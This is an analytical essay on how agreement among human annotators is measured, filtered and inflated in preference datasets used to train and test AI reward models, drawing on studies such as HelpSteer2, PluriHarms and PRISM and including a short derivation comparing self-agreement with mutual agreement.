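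In the calibration rounds for *Reward Lightning*, annotators rated 200 pairs of videos, then discussed their disagreements to "unify their subjective standards". For some kinds of pair, the researchers set the winner by rule, so that a real video always beat a synthetic one. High agreement after such training shows that annotators learned the standard.

Adjudication is easier to defend when a question has a correct answer. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used it to build the test set for their survey of annotation in language-processing papers. Two people read each paper, discussed their differences and brought in a third person if they couldn't resolve them. Before discussion, the two readers agreed on 79.2% of entries, with an alpha of 0.585. Most of the questions were factual, such as whether a paper reported annotators' pay, so the readers could check the text.

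The survey found that for 90.4% of tasks, researchers reported how they recruited annotators, and for 86.0%, how many items the annotators labeled. They often left out other details, such as pay, adjudication and agreement values. Reporting was worse when annotators evaluated a model than when they helped build a dataset, and it improved more slowly after 2022. A reader who finds a high kappa in one of these papers may therefore have no way to learn what researchers did to the labels before calculating it.

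For *Omni-Reward*, three doctoral students in computer science compared answers, images, videos and sounds according to written criteria. The team discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the students could not reach a consensus. That second group is about a fifth of the samples that reached preference labeling. The paper reports an alpha of 0.701 without saying whether it includes the samples that lacked consensus. If it doesn't, deleting them could have raised the reported agreement considerably. For example, if any two students agreed on 85% of the samples that were kept, and all three gave different labels (A, B and tie) to those deleted for lack of consensus, agreement across both groups would have been about 68%. The written criteria do make some of the agreement easier to trust, because the students didn't have to guess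 which quality mattered.

Deleting comparisons on which annotators disagree also affects tests of AI judges. *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, checked its AI judges against a "golden set" of comparisons on which all three annotators had agreed. If opinion divides 60 to 40 on half of the comparisons and 95 to 5 on the other half, only a quarter of the unanimous comparisons will come from the contested half. A judge can do well on such a set without representing divided opinion.

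Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a rule for deleting the labels of ordinary users, who sometimes see two chatbot answers and click on the better one. One answer would come from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and the developer would keep the labels of users who seem attentive because they favor the stronger one. In their formula, a user picks the stronger model with probability

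$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive person picks that model. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a user who picks it half the time gets an estimated $\eta$ of zero. That user may be clicking at random, or may read every word and like the weaker model's plainer style. The main analysis assumes that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, though Cai and Li suggest grouping users when it isn't.

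### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* gives the most direct evidence on the causes of disagreement. Three of its researchers developed a list of causes using other examples, then read 50 pairs with divided labels from each dataset and marked every cause that seemed to apply.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
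| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports a weaker claim, because the researchers inferred causes by reading the answers and did not ask the annotators or have them judge the pairs again. If one careless annotator habitually chose long answers and another chose short ones, their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. The researchers' own agreement on the causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

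The first row is evidence against the idea that annotators all follow one shortcut. If they all chose the longer answer, they would rarely disagree because of length.

Few of these disagreements are about moral values, and the same is probably true of the agreement. In HelpSteer2, ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94. A general impression of an answer may influence both ratings, but the simplest explanation is that when annotators agree an answer is helpful, they mostly agree that it is correct. That agreement is real, but it is little evidence that they share views on politics, manners or risk.

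Reward models then tend to obscure the disagreement that remains. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the difference between the scores it gave to two answers. The difference averaged 1.57 when annotators had agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most had called a tie. When annotators had strong preferences for opposite answers, it averaged 1.34, much closer to the figure for a clear win than for a tie. A model that predicted a range of scores instead of a single one was better at distinguishing pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

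PluriHarms is closer to a test of values. People agreed when a request was plainly harmful or plainly innocent. Among six such requests, added as a check, the harmful ones had an average rating of 92 out of 100 and the innocent ones 7. Opinions varied more on the 150 main requests, which were mostly borderline by design. The content of a request explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Annotators' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to act in combination. Much of the rest could be stable personal opinion or momentary noise. Annotators rated each request only once, so the ratings alone don't distinguish the two.

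### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure the noise in PRISM and PluriHarms by finding near-identical items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests. In four of the pairs, the researchers expected one request to score higher, so a difference there isn't necessarily a contradiction. The paper's counts also conflict, since a later breakdown of the same seven pairs implies about 370 differences above 15 points. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are better evidence, and 17% of their ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety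 controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own similar pairs, and they treat this as typical behavior. But the 683 pairs can come from at most 683 of the 1,500 participants, so the median describes a minority who happened to repeat themselves. A changed score also may not mean a changed preference, because participants rated up to four answers at once, and the same greeting can score higher beside three bad answers than beside three better ones.

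Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms requests, or about 28 of 150. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. The paper's abstract presents this gap between the two groups as the effect of filtering, but if the groups were equal in size, dropping the more inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

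The flips are hard to interpret without a comparison to panels shrunk at random, which would also flip some requests because most were borderline. If 52 of 100 annotators call a request harmful, a majority in a random half of the panel will disagree about 27% of the time. Severe scoring may also make annotators look more consistent. Someone who gives nearly every request a score above 90 can't contradict themselves by 15 points, but someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Filtering would then favor severe judges over moderate ones, regardless of whose views were more settled.

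One objection is that these annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and that the inconsistency varied with wording and content. This only partly answers the objection, because PluriHarms had three attention checks among more than 150 items, and people could stop paying attention between them. Another objection is that a richer statistical model could account for the noise. The researchers reply that different failures need different remedies. A developer should discard a rating with no preference behind it, but should rewrite the question if the answer depends on its wording.

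Testing every label would cost too much, so the study suggests repeating a small subset. It did not establish how common the problem is in other datasets or whether filtering produces better reward models. Annotators' traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a company couldn't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring.

### Comparing mutual agreement with self-agreement

Repeated items would also let a developer test whether annotators match each other more often than they match themselves, which would point to copying, coordination or selection. Suppose two independent annotators choose answer A with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ each time they see a pair. Their self-agreement and their agreement with each other are

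$$S_i = p_i^2 + (1 - p_i)^2 \qquad M = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Subtracting $M$ from the average self-agreement leaves half of $(p_1 - p_2)^2$ for answer A and the same again for answer B, so

$$\frac{S_1 + S_2}{2} - M = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

If one annotator picks a label with probability 0.9 and another picks it with probability 0.6, their average self-agreement is 67% and their mutual agreement is 58%. The difference is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between their probabilities. Because a square can't be negative, expected mutual agreement can't exceed average self-agreement, either on a single item or on average over a dataset. With more than two possible labels, the difference is half the sum of the squared gaps for each label, so the same limit holds.

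Selection alone can raise the agreement in a dataset. Suppose two annotators each independently choose A 60% of the time on every pair. Each gives the same answer twice 52% of the time, and they agree with each other equally often. If the developer deletes every pair on which they differed, their agreement on the remaining pairs is 100%, but each will repeat only about 54% of those labels when asked again.

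If annotators repeat 80% of their own labels but match each other on only 70%, the gap means that the average of $(p_1 - p_2)^2$ is 0.10, so their probabilities of choosing a given response typically differ by about 0.32. More careful work won't remove this disagreement between people, and developers should want to know how large it is before calling a dataset a record of shared preferences.

A fair comparison of self-agreement with mutual agreement uses labels made the same length of time apart. If annotators repeat the work a week later, the developer should compare one person's first label with another person's second. Otherwise, a change in the guidelines during that week would lower self-agreement but not mutual agreement, making honest annotators look like copiers. Annotators who remember their first answers will also agree with themselves too often, which can hide copying.

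No published figures allow this test yet. The 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* cannot be compared directly with the 73% mutual agreement on other projects, because the people, items and answer scales were different. The 68% also comes from only 75 comparisons made by ten people. Even if those comparisons are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. Detecting a five-point difference would take around 700 repeated pairs.

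The test would miss shared shortcuts. It would also miss the effect of a suggested answer shown both times, because the suggestion makes each annotator more likely to choose the same label again.

### How much vendors' incentives explain

Vendors' incentives don't seem necessary to explain the agreement in raw labels. OpenAI's researchers didn't work for a vendor, and they agreed with each other about as often as its paid annotators did. InstructGPT's unscreened annotators agreed more than its screened ones. HelpSteer2's first labels did come through a vendor, Scale AI, but their kappa was below 0.5. Pressure to conform may have raised that figure, but the annotators were still far from unanimous.

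Incentives matter more for the high agreement figures, and the buyer's incentives are at least as important as the vendor's. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's researchers collected several labels per sample because early tests had convinced them that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. They kept only the three labels closest to one another, to avoid interference from outliers. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, while the same base model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's unfiltered data. But the two datasets also differ in the quality of the answers, and every RewardBench question has a preset winner, so the test can't measure how filtering affects contested pairs.

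The wording of a task can change agreement by several percentage points even when incentives stay the same. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. In *RMB*, student annotators were paid a piece rate for both kinds of judgment and agreed on 70% of helpfulness judgments and 86% of harmlessness judgments.

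None of the agreement rates in this section comes from an experiment that assigned pay or time limits at random. The projects differ in pay, people, items and instructions all at once, so comparing PRISM's hourly workers with a vendor's annotators can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

HelpSteer3-Preference has the most suggestive evidence of a vendor's influence. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled general, scientific and programming questions, most often called one answer "better". Those from Translated, who handled requests in other languages, more often said "slightly better". The paper suggests that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, but also that the multilingual requests may have been easier, leaving less difference between the answers. The older HelpSteer2-Preference favors the explanation based on easier requests,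 because its labels also cluster around the middle of the scale even though they came from Scale AI. However, Scale AI could have changed its training between the two datasets. Sending the same few hundred pairs of answers to both vendors would show whether their annotators judge differently.
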